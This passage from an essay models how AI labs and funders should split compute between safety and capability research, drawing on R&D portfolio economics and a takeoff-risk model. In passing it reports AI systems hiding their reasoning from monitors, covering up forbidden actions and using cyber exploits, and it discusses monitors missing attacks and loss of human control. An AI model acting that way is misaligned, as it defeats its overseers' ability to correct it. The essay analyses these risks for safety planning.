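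The concern that safety research encourages release also doesn't apply equally to all of it. Research that reveals a hidden fault makes release less likely, while research that only hides the symptoms makes it more likely. Some people object to human feedback training for this reason, since it teaches a model not to do things that look bad. Christiano replies that researchers can still train models without it, and that the method helps them create realistic examples of a model misleading its supervisors. His reply answers the worry about what researchers can study, but a company could still be reassured too easily.

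Christiano responds to the complaint that safety research speeds up capability progress by arguing that it causes only a small part of that progress, because few people do it and they aren't trying to speed things up. A rough calculation supports him. If 6 per cent of researchers work on safety, and each adds a fifth as much to capabilities as a capability researcher does, safety researchers account for about 1.3 per cent of capability progress. But spillovers may be very uneven, with most projects adding nothing and one adding as much as all the others together. A funder should therefore assess projects individually, especially any that would make models much easier to sell.

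Christiano also argues that holding back useful methods would cause trouble later, because people would underestimate AI for longer and then rush to invest when they found out what it could do. A commenter replies that it would be better still if everyone agreed not to rush. That is true, but a single research team can't create that agreement by withholding its methods.

### The case for stronger models

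Some people think capability research helps safety by giving researchers something realistic to study. Christiano expects most of the useful safety work to come when people have models close to the dangerous ones, because only those will show serious forms of deception. In a small example from work on the safety tax, Huang and colleagues found that training a model to reason had raised its rate of harmful answers from 16.7 to 60.4 per cent, which nobody could have measured before such models existed.

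Stronger models can also do some of the safety research, as the experiments with AI agents showed. One of Christiano's critics doubts that this makes stronger models worth the risk, because reckless developers can use them too and people have less reason to trust an assistant that is better at deceiving them.

The need to study strong models is a good argument for giving safety researchers access to them, but a weaker one for more capability research, since labs are building stronger models anyway. Whether the benefits of capability research to safety justify doing more of it depends on how much safety research is being done. Suppose the capability project from the table above, which adds 0.015 points to the hazard, also makes all safety research 5 per cent more productive. Each unit of safety progress then reduces the hazard by an extra 0.0005 points. The safety field would have to make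 30 units of progress a year for these extra reductions to cancel the added hazard. At six units a year, they would cancel only a fifth of it.

### How spillovers change the share

A philanthropist who adds new money to safety research should apply the net-effect test in full. The safety project with a medium spillover lowers the hazard by 0.004 points instead of 0.010, so it is worth only 40 per cent as much as its safety results alone. If every available project were like that and returns followed the logarithmic curve, the best budget would fall to 40 per cent of its previous size. On a square-root curve, it would fall to 16 per cent. But projects differ, so the philanthropist should shift the budget towards those with small spillovers before cutting it.

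A lab dividing a fixed budget faces a different choice, because whatever it doesn't give to safety goes to capability research. Moving a unit of effort from the capability project to a safety project with no spillover would lower the hazard by 0.025 points. With the medium spillover, the reduction is 0.019 points, so the spillover removes about a quarter of the benefit for the lab, compared with 60 per cent for the philanthropist. The move is worthwhile even for the project with the large spillover, which would be a bad use of new money. Spillovers therefore give a lab less reason than a philanthropist to reduce its safety share, but they also make it easier to meet a fixed compute rule with work that mostly improves the product.

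Spillovers from capability to safety research are a reason to change what the safety budget pays for. If better models will soon avoid common misconceptions without extra safety work, a safety team can leave that problem to capability researchers and work on keeping models honest under pressure. The lab's safety share needn't fall, because plenty of other safety problems remain. Publishing the results can raise both *a* and *b*, since rivals may adopt the safeguard, the capability improvement or both.

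Complementarity between safety and capability research makes the best split less extreme. While the safety team is small, a capability advance adds little to its output, so the lab does better to build up the team first. Once the team is large, better models can raise its output substantially, and moving still more effort from capability research to safety brings a smaller gain.

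## Dividing a budget by comparing marginal returns

A budget is well divided when the last unit of effort is worth the same in every use. If another block of chips would be worth 3 in safety research and 2 in capability research, a lab gains by moving one block from capability to safety. As it moves more blocks, the marginal return falls in safety research and rises in capability research, and the lab should stop when the two are equal. Economists who study R&D portfolios (sets of research projects that share one budget) apply the same rule to any number of uses, so a lab could add serving customers as a third.

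Marginal returns can be equal even when funding isn't, because another dollar can be worth the same in a large field as in a small one. A dollar's worth here is what remains after allowing for its spillovers. As an exception to the rule of equalizing returns, a use should get nothing if even its first dollar is worth less than the last dollar everywhere else.

### Splitting a budget two ways

Let s be the share of the budget that goes to safety research, and let results in both fields grow with effort raised to the power α, a number between 0 and 1. With α at 1/2, this is the square-root curve. As α approaches 0, returns diminish as fast as on the logarithmic one. Let v be the value of safety research relative to capability research when both get the same effort. The lab then wants to make this sum as large as possible:

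v × s^α + (1 − s)^α

Moving a little more of the budget to safety adds v × α × s^(α−1) and loses α × (1 − s)^(α−1). Setting the gain equal to the loss and rearranging gives

s / (1 − s) = v^(1/(1 − α))

The left side is the safety-to-capability ratio. If α is 1/2, the right side is v squared, so a lab that values safety research half as highly as capability research should choose a ratio of 1 to 4, or a safety share of 20 per cent.

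The formula can also be used in reverse, to find the relative value of safety research that would justify the share a lab has chosen. If a lab gives safety 6 per cent of its research, the ratio of safety to capability research is about 0.064, and the square root of that is about 0.25. The lab is therefore acting as if safety research were worth a quarter as much as capability research.

| Safety share, per cent | Implied value, α near 0 | α = 1/4 | α = 1/2 | α = 3/4 |
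|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 25 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| 33 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| 50 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Someone who values the two kinds of research equally should want to split effort equally between them, whatever the value of α. If that person ran a lab that put 6 per cent of its effort into safety, and α were 1/2, the next unit of effort would be worth four times as much in safety as in capability research.

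The exponent matters more for how strongly the share should respond when people revise their estimate of the value of safety research. With α at 1/2, doubling that value from 0.25 to 0.5 raises the best share from 6 to 20 per cent. With α at 3/4, doubling it from 0.5 to 1 raises the best share from 6 to 50 per cent. When returns diminish slowly, a small difference in value between safety and other research justifies a very lopsided budget.

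The formula assumes that safety and capability research turn compute into results equally well, but safety research usually needs less compute. It would therefore be unfair to conclude that Anthropic values safety a quarter as much as capability because safety gets 6 per cent of its research compute. The implied value is more informative when it is calculated from total spending, including salaries.

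### When a catastrophe would cancel the benefits

Adding the two values together has an odd consequence. A lab could make up for a large risk of catastrophe with enough capability progress, even though nobody would enjoy that progress after the catastrophe. A better formula multiplies the benefits of capability research by the probability of avoiding a catastrophe:

(1 − s)^α × exp(−H₀ × e^(−ks))

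H₀ is the total hazard over the whole period if nobody does safety research. The probability of avoiding a catastrophe is then exp(−H₀), so a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe means H₀ is about 0.29. k measures how well safety research works. If k is 5, spending a tenth of the budget on safety cuts the hazard by 39 per cent.

The best share is the one at which another unit of safety research raises the chance of survival by the same proportion as it lowers the benefits:

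k × H₀ × e^(−ks) = α / (1 − s)

The table below gives the solutions for α = 1/2. All the parameters are illustrative. Nobody has measured k, and the probabilities of catastrophe are meant only to cover a wide range of opinion.

| k | Cut in hazard from a tenth of the budget | Best safety share at 5 per cent risk | At 10 per cent risk | At 25 per cent risk | At 75 per cent risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
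| 2 | 18% | 0% | 0% | 5% | 50% |
| 5 | 39% | 0% | 1% | 17% | 42% |
| 10 | 63% | 0.2% | 7% | 16% | 30% |
| 20 | 86% | 3% | 7% | 12% | 19% |

With k at 5 and a 25 per cent risk, the best share of 17 per cent lowers the risk to about 11 per cent and gives up 9 per cent of the benefits of capability research. When the risk is low, more effective safety research (a higher k) justifies a larger share, because the first experiments become worth doing. But when the risk is 75 per cent, the best share falls from 50 to 19 per cent as k rises from 2 to 20, because a small team can then remove most of the hazard.

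The zeros are surprising, since few people would accept a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe and do nothing about it. With k at 5, moving the first 1 per cent of the budget to safety reduces the benefits of capability research by 0.5 per cent but raises the chance of survival by only about 0.26 per cent, so the lab loses by moving it. The best share stays at zero until the risk reaches 9.5 per cent. As in Jones's model with its units corrected, the zeros come from assuming that the first unit of safety research has only a modest return. On a square-root curve, the first unit has an enormous return, so the best share is never zero. If a field still has some cheap and valuable experiments to do, the zero results from the choice of curve.

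The second and more important reason for the zero is that the formula includes only the loss of the benefits of capability research, but in a catastrophe people would also lose everything they already have. Suppose that what they already have is worth nine times the most that capability research could add. The first factor then becomes 9 + (1 − s)^α. With k at 5, the best share rises from zero to 29 per cent at a 5 per cent risk, and from 17 to 58 per cent at a 25 per cent risk. So someone who defends a very small share on these grounds has to believe either that the risk is low and safety research works poorly, or that a catastrophe would take away little besides the gains from AI. The second belief might be reasonable for a catastrophe that ruins an industry, but it makes no sense for extinction.

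### Spreading bets among safety agendas

The same rule applies within the safety budget to research agendas such as interpretability, control and evaluation. But what each agenda adds depends on which others succeed, so comparing them one at a time is not enough.

If ten agendas each have a 10 per cent chance of solving a problem that only has to be solved once, and their chances are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is 65 per cent. If they all depend on the same assumption and either all succeed or all fail, the probability is 10 per cent. The expected number of successes is one in both cases. An investor who bought shares in ten companies with these odds would expect the same profit either way, and would dislike the second case only because it is riskier. A safety funder gets much less from the second case, because extra solutions to a solved problem add little.

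Correlation also weakens safeguards that back each other up. If a monitor and a filter each miss 10 per cent of attacks, and their misses are independent, 1 per cent of attacks get past both. But if developers train both on the same examples, the two may miss the same attacks, and up to 10 per cent could get through.

The advice reverses when a solution has several necessary parts. A lab may need one method to detect deception and another to remove it, each with an even chance of working. If the chances are independent, the lab has a 25 per cent chance of getting both. If one discovery would deliver both, the chance is 50 per cent. A funder should spread money across rival answers to the same question, but has less reason to spread it across the parts of a single answer. Minimum project sizes also limit how far a funder should spread money, since ten undersized teams may produce nothing.

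Shareholders usually want less variance, because they keep the average result of everything they own. A safety team that tries several methods can often keep the best result and drop the others, so variance can help it. Suppose a cautious method always scores 5 out of 10, while a risky one scores 0 or 10 with equal probability. The best of four cautious methods scores 5, while the best of four independent risky methods averages about 9.4. If the team can't tell which method succeeded, variance is a disadvantage for it too.

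Funders' usual procedures work against both diversity and variance. Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023), in *Choose Your Moments*, note that science agencies typically judge proposals by a simple average of reviewers' scores, and that novel ideas seldom get consistently high scores. A proposal that two reviewers rate 9 and a third rates 2 averages 6.7, and loses to one that all three rate 7. A funder who wants a few long shots has to set money aside for proposals that divide the reviewers.

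The number of decision-makers also affects how varied the research is. *If You Had One Shot* compares markets in which many firms run one experiment each with markets in which firms run several. Firms with only one experiment tend to all choose the most promising approach. A firm with several has a reason to spread them across approaches, because experiments on the same approach would probably fail together. In data on drug development, a rise of one standard deviation in the diversity of drug targets raised the chance that at least one drug reached Phase 1, the first stage of human trials, by 25.9 percentage points. Safety research has many small groups with one main project each, so it may have less variety than one would expect from the number of groups. AI agents don't automatically add variety. For example, they produced near-identical methods for reducing sycophancy.

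### The interpretability teams' choice

In December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team publicly made a choice of this kind. For years it had mainly aimed to understand neural networks fully, by breaking them into interpretable parts and working out how the parts interact. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team now focuses more on work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on new ways to describe how models think at different levels of detail.

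Lindsey argues mostly that near-term work has become more valuable. Developers have relied on models' written reasoning to catch problems, but newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Tools that inspect a model's internal activity could fill the gap. AI systems have also seriously misbehaved, using cyber exploits against real people and systems and trying to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators need to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

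Judged by marginal returns, the team could be right even if its earlier work was excellent, because another year of work on monitors is worth more when models are harder to monitor by other means.

Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes a move from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems whose solutions researchers can test on today's models. Nanda gives some of the evidence for the move in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. His team spent most of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, a technique for separating a model's internal activity into interpretable pieces. In the first half of the year they improved their scores without learning much about whether the technique was useful. When they then tried it on practical tasks, it was good at suggesting explanations nobody had thought of, but much simpler methods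 beat it when researchers already knew which concept they were looking for. He now gives open-ended exploration about two weeks before checking whether it has produced anything that helps with a task.

Each team's decision looks sensible by itself, but together they leave the field less diversified, since two of the largest interpretability teams have moved in the same direction for overlapping reasons. If monitoring based on internal activity fails against more capable models, both will have lost time on it. An outside funder should take this into account. The long-term programme may have a low marginal return for a team that has worked on it for years, but a higher one for a philanthropist once the big teams have left, provided it can still produce results in time. If it would be worth three times as much as near-term work, but only when dangerous AI is at least five years away, the funder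 should favour it only if they think the chance of having those five years is above one in three.

### An energy budget divided this way

Energy researchers have applied the whole procedure to a real budget. *Improving Decision Making for Public R&D Investment in Energy* (Chan and Diaz Anadon, 2016) looked at how the US Department of Energy should divide its money among six areas of research.

Chan and Diaz Anadon started with expert elicitation, a structured way of getting specialists to state their uncertainty in numbers. Between 2009 and 2011, about 100 experts recommended a research budget for their own area and predicted what 25 technologies would cost in 2030. Each gave low, middle and high estimates, then repeated them for budgets of half, one and ten times the recommended amount. The main analysis used one representative expert in each area, whose cost estimates were close to the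 average.

They then drew 1,200 sets of future costs from these predictions, allowing for some technologies to improve together, as batteries for cars and for the grid might. They ran each set through a detailed model of the American energy system to calculate which technologies people would use and the economic surplus (the combined gain to buyers and sellers). From the 1,200 results they estimated the average surplus for 262,144 possible budgets, fitted a smooth surface through these estimates, and searched it for the best division of each total.

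The table shows two of the totals they considered. The marginal return is the extra economic surplus in 2030 from spending one more dollar a year on research.

| Research area | Best spending, $2.5 billion total | Marginal return | Best spending, $12.5 billion total | Marginal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy storage | $0.08 billion | $190 | $0.55 billion | $2.80 |
| Solar | $0.10 billion | $95 | $1.06 billion | $2.80 |
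| Bioenergy | $0.15 billion | $73 | $1.59 billion | $2.80 |
| Vehicles | $0.33 billion | $31 | $2.87 billion | $2.80 |
| Nuclear | $0.60 billion | $15 | $3.30 billion | $2.80 |
| Fossil fuels | $1.25 billion | $8.10 | $3.13 billion | $2.80 |

At $12.5 billion the marginal returns are equal, as the rule requires, though nuclear research gets six times as much as storage. At $2.5 billion the returns differ widely. Moving a dollar from fossil fuels to storage would seem to add about $180, but Chan and Diaz Anadon didn't allow that move in their analysis. The experts had not considered budgets below half of what they recommended, and Chan and Diaz Anadon didn't want to guess what would happen at those levels.

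The six representative experts together recommended spending $5.3 billion, including $2.85 billion on fossil fuels and $100 million on storage. For a similar total of $5 billion, the best division was $1.25 billion for fossil fuels and $660 million for storage, with the rest going to other areas. Each expert had judged one area without weighing it against the others. A lab that adds up how much compute each safety team says it needs will probably make the same mistake.

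I would not lean on the exact dollar amounts, and a reader shouldn't either.

They rely on one expert per area, leave out most environmental damage, and use predictions made before American gas prices fell. The ranking of areas is more robust, since optimising for lower carbon emissions gave a very similar one. Larger budgets made the outcome better on average but more uncertain.

Safety funders could copy the first half of this procedure by asking specialists how far a project would reduce a particular fault with half its present budget, the same budget, and ten times as much. The second half is harder to copy because the energy model estimates the economic surplus from cheaper batteries, while no accepted model estimates how much reducing faults would lower the chance of catastrophe.

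### Which conclusions survive uncertain inputs

The inputs to this comparison are very uncertain, which is a good reason to distrust any single best share. If a 5 per cent risk gives a share of zero and a 75 per cent risk gives 42 per cent, a funder can get almost any answer by choosing the risk. But the comparison is still useful, because some choices do badly under nearly every assumption, and a funder can rule those out without settling which assumptions are right.

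Kanyako, Baker and Anthoff (2022) compared ways to divide an energy research budget in *Low carbon energy R&D portfolios that are robust when models and experts disagree*. They combined three sets of expert predictions with three models of climate damage, which gave nine views of the future. With five technologies and three levels of spending on each, there were 243 possible portfolios. They discarded a portfolio only if another one did better under all nine views. With a carbon tax of $125 a tonne, 16 portfolios remained, all with high spending on solar power and on electricity from biomass. The views still differed on nuclear research, mostly because the damage models differed. Policymakers could therefore agree on solar and biomass immediately while still debating nuclear. There was less agreement under weaker climate policies, with 37 portfolios remaining at a $50 tax and 56 with no policy.

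The table shows how much a funder would lose by choosing a safety share based on a wrong estimate of the risk. It uses the formula in which a catastrophe cancels the benefits, with α = 1/2 and k = 5. Each loss is relative to the best share for the actual level of risk.

| Safety share chosen | Loss if the risk is 5 per cent | Loss if it is 25 per cent | Loss if it is 75 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
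| 0% | 0% | 7% | 61% |
| 6% | 2% | 3% | 46% |
| 17% | 6% | 0% | 22% |
| 25% | 10% | 1% | 9% |
| 33% | 15% | 4% | 2% |
| 42% | 20% | 9% | 0% |

Underfunding safety when the risk is high loses more than overfunding it when the risk is low. Giving safety a third of the budget when the risk is 5 per cent loses 15 per cent of the possible value, while giving it 6 per cent when the risk is 75 per cent loses almost half. This asymmetry doesn't depend much on k. For values of k from 2 to 20, a 6 per cent share loses between 27 and 46 per cent when the risk is 75 per cent, while a one-third share loses at most 18 per cent at any of the three risks.

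A cautious funder might choose the share whose largest loss is smallest, a rule called minimax regret, which here gives about 25 per cent. A funder who finds the three risks equally believable and maximises the average result should choose about 26 per cent, which is higher than the 20 per cent average of the best shares for the three risks.

Both answers depend on taking the 75 per cent risk seriously. If the funder can rule out any risk above 25 per cent, the share that minimises the worst-case loss falls to about 7 per cent, close to the share of research compute that Anthropic now devotes to safety. Under this formula, a sceptic who gives the three risks weights of 80, 15 and 5 per cent should spend almost nothing on safety. All of these shares rise again if the formula counts what people already have as well as what AI would add.

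Gan applies minimax regret to a more detailed model of a lab's compute and finds that fixing a constant share before anyone knows how well safety research works has little downside within the range tested. The exception is when safety work also advances capabilities, because learning about that effect changes which shares the regulator can accept. The catastrophe probabilities in that model are judgments too, so the finding supports committing to a share early but doesn't establish what that share should be.

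When experts disagree, a funder also has to decide how to combine their views. *Ambiguous Aggregation of Expert Opinions* (Athanassoglou, Bosetti and de Maere d'Aertrycke, 2012) treats this as a choice that depends partly on the decision-maker's attitude to uncertainty about which experts to trust. Two funders with the same evidence could therefore reasonably choose different shares. A share near zero would be harder to defend, unless they had good grounds for ruling out the high risks or for thinking that extra safety research achieves very little.

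## Choosing where extra compute for safety comes from

A lab that raises its safety share can take the compute from capability research, which delays better models, or from customers, which reduces their service now but lets capability progress continue at full speed. Gan compares the two sources by how much risk each removes per unit of service customers lose.

The analysis covers a takeoff that begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when it outperforms top human experts at almost every cognitive task. In the baseline, the lab gives 50 per cent of its compute to capability research, 5 per cent to safety research and 45 per cent to customers. At full speed the takeoff lasts 18 months, and the probability of catastrophe, defined as a permanent loss of human control over AI, is 75 per cent.

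The 18 months and the 75 per cent are judgments, not estimates from data. Gan takes them from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that has also proposed minimum compute shares for safety and customers. Lifland and colleagues, who wrote that proposal, gave the numbers "for the sake of example" and said they were highly uncertain about them. Gan therefore also reports results for a 25 per cent risk.

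### Capability, safety knowledge and hazard

Capability progress is faster when research gets more compute and when the models that help with it are better. Let F be capability, which runs from 0 at the start of the takeoff to 1 at the end. K is the lab's total compute, which doubles every six months, and x is the share that goes to capability research. Then

pace of progress = φ(F) × √(x × K)

Here φ(F) is the speed of research with a model of capability F, and it rises tenfold over the takeoff. Because of the square root, a lab that halves its research share slows progress by only 29 per cent at first and finishes about four months late.

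Safety research builds up knowledge, S, that lowers the hazard from then on. The lab gains half of its usual knowledge without dedicated compute, and the other half grows with the square root of safety's share, s:

knowledge gained per month = 0.086 × (½ + ½ × √(s / 5%))

Doubling the safety share from 5 to 10 per cent speeds up learning by about a fifth. The learning rate of 0.086 is also based on a borrowed judgment. Lifland and colleagues guessed that good regulation could cut the 75 per cent risk to about 40 per cent, and Gan chose the rate so that a 12-month pause at the start would reduce the risk by the same amount. This makes safety research very productive, halving the hazard every eight months even at a 5 per cent share.

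The hazard has two parts. A dangerous model may cause a catastrophe in any month that the lab runs it, and training a stronger model is risky however long it takes. Safety knowledge reduces both parts by the same proportion:

hazard per month = (h(F) + k(F) × pace of progress) × e^(−S)

h(F) is the monthly risk from having models of capability F, and k(F) is the risk from each unit of capability gained. A slower lab spends more months exposed to h(F) but takes the same steps in capability. If H is the total hazard over the takeoff, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H).

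Gan assumes that three-quarters of the full-speed hazard comes in the second half of the capability gains. In the baseline, progress is so much faster by then that this half happens in only about the last three months.

### What customers lose

Customers value both better models and more compute, with diminishing returns:

value of services = √(model quality × customers' compute)

A regulator tries to make catastrophe as unlikely as possible within two limits. No capability may arrive more than 12 months late, and customers may lose at most a fixed percentage of the services they would have had during the takeoff. Gan calls that percentage the service budget and usually sets it at 11.5 per cent, or about two months of average service.

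If customers provide all the extra compute at a constant rate, this budget allows a safety share of 14.77 per cent, which raises safety from 9 to 23 per cent of research compute. Customers' share falls from 45 to 35.2 per cent. They lose more than a fifth of their compute but only 11.5 per cent of its value, because they can give up the least useful work first. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 58 per cent.

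### Which source is cheaper

If the lab wants one more percentage point of its compute for safety, taking it from capability research lowers the risk more than taking it from customers, because slower progress also gives safety researchers more time before each stronger model arrives. By the end of the takeoff, the delay is only about three days. Slower progress also lengthens exposure to each model, but in the baseline the extra time for learning matters over five times as much.

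How much customers lose from the delay depends on whether the lab can serve them with the compute it no longer needs for capability research once the takeoff ends. If it can use all of it, their share of compute rises from 45 to 95 per cent, so they lose a lot with each day of delay. If it can't use any, perhaps because it built that compute for training, their share stays at 45 per cent and the delay only makes them wait longer for better models. The table gives approximate results for one more percentage point of safety compute.

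| Source | Fall in catastrophe probability, percentage points | Services lost, per cent | Points gained per 1 per cent of services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Capability research, if the freed compute can serve customers | 1.7 | 2.1 | 0.8 |
| Capability research, if it can't | 1.7 | 1.2 | 1.5 |

Moving a percentage point of compute to safety removes 25 per cent more hazard if it comes from capability research rather than from customers. Capability research is therefore the better source as long as customers lose less than 25 per cent more in services that way. The two sources are equally good if customers can use 63.5 per cent of the lab's compute after the takeoff. Above that threshold, the extra compute for safety should come from customers, and below it, some should come from capability research too. For example, if customers can never use more than 45 per cent,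 the best constant split leaves their share unchanged and cuts capability research to 40.7 per cent, which lowers the risk from 58 per cent to 55.

The threshold rises with the service budget, because customers who have already lost a lot of compute have only valuable uses left to give up. Once the budget passes about 30 per cent, capability research is the better source even if customers could use everything it frees. The next table shows the lowest risk Gan found for three budgets when the shares can change during the takeoff.

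| Service budget | Risk if only customers pay | Risk if research may also pay and the freed compute can serve customers | Risk if research may also pay and it can't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.5% | 51% | 51% | 50% |
| 34.5% | 36% | 34% | 28% |
| 69.1% | 30% | 21% | 15% |

Where the extra compute for safety comes from hardly affects the risk when the budget is small. If the budget is large, though, a lab that refuses to slow its capability research could face twice as much risk as if it slowed that research.

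### Why early spending wins

Most of the drop in risk from 75 to 51 per cent comes from the extra compute itself, since a constant safety share already lowers the risk to 58 per cent. The other seven points come from using more of that compute early. Customers lose the same 11.5 per cent of services either way, but with early use the lab starts with more than a third of its compute in safety research and gradually returns to 5 per cent. If the full-speed risk is 25 per cent, a constant share lowers it to 16 per cent and early use lowers it to 14.

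A simpler plan does nearly as well, with a risk of 52 per cent. The lab gives safety 25.8 per cent until capability reaches 0.3, then returns safety's share to 5 per cent. Calling this "early" is slightly misleading, because capability takes about 12 of the 18 months to reach 0.3. In the more detailed plan, safety's share stays above 5 per cent until about month 15.

Knowledge gained early is valuable because it protects against nearly all of the danger. Only about 12 per cent of the full-speed hazard comes in the first 12 months. By then, the simple plan has cut the remaining hazard by 48 per cent compared with a 5 per cent share. A constant 14.77 per cent share has cut it by 31 per cent at that point, and by only 43 per cent at the end.

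Customers also lose fewer services if the compute is diverted to safety early. The first 12 months make up two-thirds of the takeoff but only 43 per cent of the services customers receive during it, because the lab has fewer chips and weaker models then.

The case for early spending would be weaker if safety research became much easier later. Lifland and colleagues think extra time is most valuable late in a takeoff, partly because smarter AI systems can help with alignment. In Gan's baseline, better models make capability research ten times as fast but don't speed up safety research at all. Assuming no speedup for safety research looks too pessimistic, at least for faults that AI agents can already measure and fix.

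Gan shows that safety compute shouldn't grow relative to customers' compute over time unless safety research becomes at least 3.2 times as productive. Even a tenfold rise in productivity wouldn't be enough if the baseline's other numbers stayed the same. But Gan assumes that the output of safety research depends on its share of compute, not the amount. If output grew with the square root of the amount, and better models also raised it tenfold, a rough calculation suggests that safety compute should grow faster than customers' compute for about the first half of the capability gains.

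The time to spend early may be close. In its amended share-sale filing, Anthropic warns that it may "imminently" meet its definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI" (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). That definition differs from full automation of software engineering, but a lab that waited until it was certain that a takeoff had started could miss some of the months when shifting compute to safety would require the least sacrifice.

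### What moves the threshold

The 63.5 per cent threshold is sensitive to several assumptions that nobody has measured well. In the table, a threshold of 95 per cent or more means capability research is the cheaper source regardless of what customers can use.

| Change from the baseline | Funding threshold, per cent |
|---|---|
| No change | 63.5 |
| Capability research starts with 35 per cent of compute, not 50 | 46.6 |
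| Capability research starts with 65 per cent | 97.4 |
| Progress responds less to compute (exponent of 0.3, not 0.5) | 98.2 |
| Progress is proportional to compute (exponent of 1) | 41.1 |
| Nine-tenths of safety learning needs no dedicated compute, not half | 116.0 |
| Extra services lose value faster (exponent of 0.25, not 0.5) | 239.9 |
| Extra services lose value more slowly (exponent of 0.75) | 42.9 |
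| The takeoff lasts 9 months | 60.6 |
| The takeoff lasts 36 months | 60.9 |

The case for taking safety compute from research is stronger when research has a large share, because each percentage point is then a smaller fraction of research compute and losing it causes less delay. The case is also stronger if progress doesn't depend much on compute. The length of the takeoff makes little difference. In a longer takeoff, taking a point from research causes a longer delay, but taking it from customers also leaves them without that compute for longer.

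The assumption about how quickly extra services lose value has the largest effect, and there is some evidence about it. If value grows with the square root of use, a 1 per cent fall in price should raise use by about 2 per cent. Gan cites estimates that the same fall raises demand for language-model output by only slightly more than 1 per cent. Extra services would then lose value so quickly that capability research should be worthwhile in every case. But these estimates cover the short run, and customers may respond more once they have time to build products around cheaper AI.

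### What Anthropic's accounts imply

Anthropic's accounts also support taking the compute from capability research. Gan calculates that research is the cheaper source if it uses more than 64 per cent of the total, however much compute customers can use. Paying customers accounted for at most 27 per cent of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026, leaving at least 73 per cent for everything else.

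Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in those six months, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Serving paying customers therefore took at most $2.4 billion of it, and those customers brought in $16.3 billion in revenue. Anthropic says demand for compute has historically exceeded its capacity. Gan infers that it sells less than customers would buy to keep chips for research, so a regulator who wanted more safety work should trim that research instead of rationing customers further.

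This argument holds only by a small margin, because the 73 per cent also includes safety research, free users and internal use. Suppose paying customers accounted for the full 27 per cent and safety used 6 per cent of research compute, which was Anthropic's estimate for one week in July. Capability research would then fall below the 64 per cent line if free users and other internal use accounted for more than about 5 per cent of all compute spending.

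The answer also varies between labs and from year to year. Anthropic's figure for 2025 was at least 62 per cent, just under the threshold. Gan cites estimates that OpenAI put about three-quarters of its compute spending into research and development in 2024, but only about half in 2025. The accounts are useful evidence about Anthropic in 2026, but a regulator shouldn't base a permanent rule for every lab on them.

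It is also unclear how much of the freed compute customers would use. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time, while the company has to pay for its compute regardless. If demand fell short, chips taken from capability research could sit idle after a takeoff. That would hurt Anthropic's investors, but in Gan's comparison it strengthens the case for slowing capability research, because customers would gain less from an early finish.

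### When safety work also advances capabilities

In Gan's minimax-regret test, which covers 13 sets of assumptions, the regulator chooses a constant split before anyone knows how well safety research works. Regret is how many percentage points higher the risk is than the regulator could have achieved by knowing the truth.

With the 11.5 per cent budget, regret is at most 0.15 points if safety work doesn't advance capabilities. The maximum rises to 5.9 points if each unit of safety compute advances capabilities as much as a fifth of a unit of capability compute does.

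Most of this regret comes from missing a chance to do more safety research, and little of it from direct harm. With the baseline's other assumptions, the spillover raises the risk under the chosen split by only 0.6 points. But it also brings better models to customers sooner, so they lose less than the budget allows. A regulator could safely use that slack to choose a larger safety share only if it knew about the spillover, because without the spillover the larger share would exceed the budget.

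Measuring spillovers could therefore be worth more to a regulator than measuring the productivity of safety research. In the test where the freed compute can serve customers, a regulator who knows whether a spillover exists can eliminate the worst-case regret, but knowing whether safety research is weak doesn't reduce it.

### When danger continues after the takeoff

In the baseline, the danger ends with the takeoff, for example because an expert-level AI that is still under control can help to align its successors. If danger remains after the takeoff, the advice about where the extra compute should come from barely changes, because the funding threshold rises from 63.5 per cent to at most 66.2 per cent, however great the remaining danger.

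The risk itself changes greatly. The table below compares full speed with a constant safety share of 14.5 per cent, the share the regret test selects for the 11.5 per cent budget if the freed compute can serve customers. The last two columns scale every hazard down so that the baseline risk is 25 per cent.

| Assumption | Full speed | With more safety | Full speed, lower hazard | With more safety, lower hazard |
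|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 75% | 58% | 25% | 16% |
| Safety research is half as productive | 94% | 88% | 43% | 36% |
| Safety research is a quarter as productive | 98% | 97% | 55% | 51% |
| A quarter of the monthly hazard remains after the takeoff | 96% | 85% | 48% | 32% |
| All of the monthly hazard remains | 99.98% | 99.25% | 83% | 64% |

Continuing danger is a reason to do more safety research, unless the situation is already almost hopeless. When danger continues, the extra research removes about 43 per cent of the total hazard, compared with 37 per cent in the baseline. With the lower hazard, this means the risk falls by 19 percentage points instead of nine. In the last row, the risk barely falls from nearly 100 per cent.

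The figures for continuing danger are also too pessimistic in one respect, because Gan keeps safety's share at 5 per cent after the takeoff, even if most of the danger is still to come. A sensible lab would instead give safety research some of the compute that capability research no longer needs.

Low productivity would do more to weaken the case for a larger safety share. If safety research is a quarter as productive as Gan assumes, the extra compute removes just 12 per cent of the hazard. If it is a tenth as productive, slowing capability research removes less hazard per point than taking compute from customers, because the lab spends longer with dangerous models and learns little in that time.

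### One lab with a fixed supply of chips

Gan models a single lab that follows the regulator's split exactly. The 12-month limit on delay represents a rival that might overtake the lab, but the rival never reacts to the lab. The limit has little influence on the baseline results because none of Gan's rules for the takeoff uses more than 5.5 months of delay. If the nearest rival were only three months behind, the limit would rule out the larger cuts to capability research.

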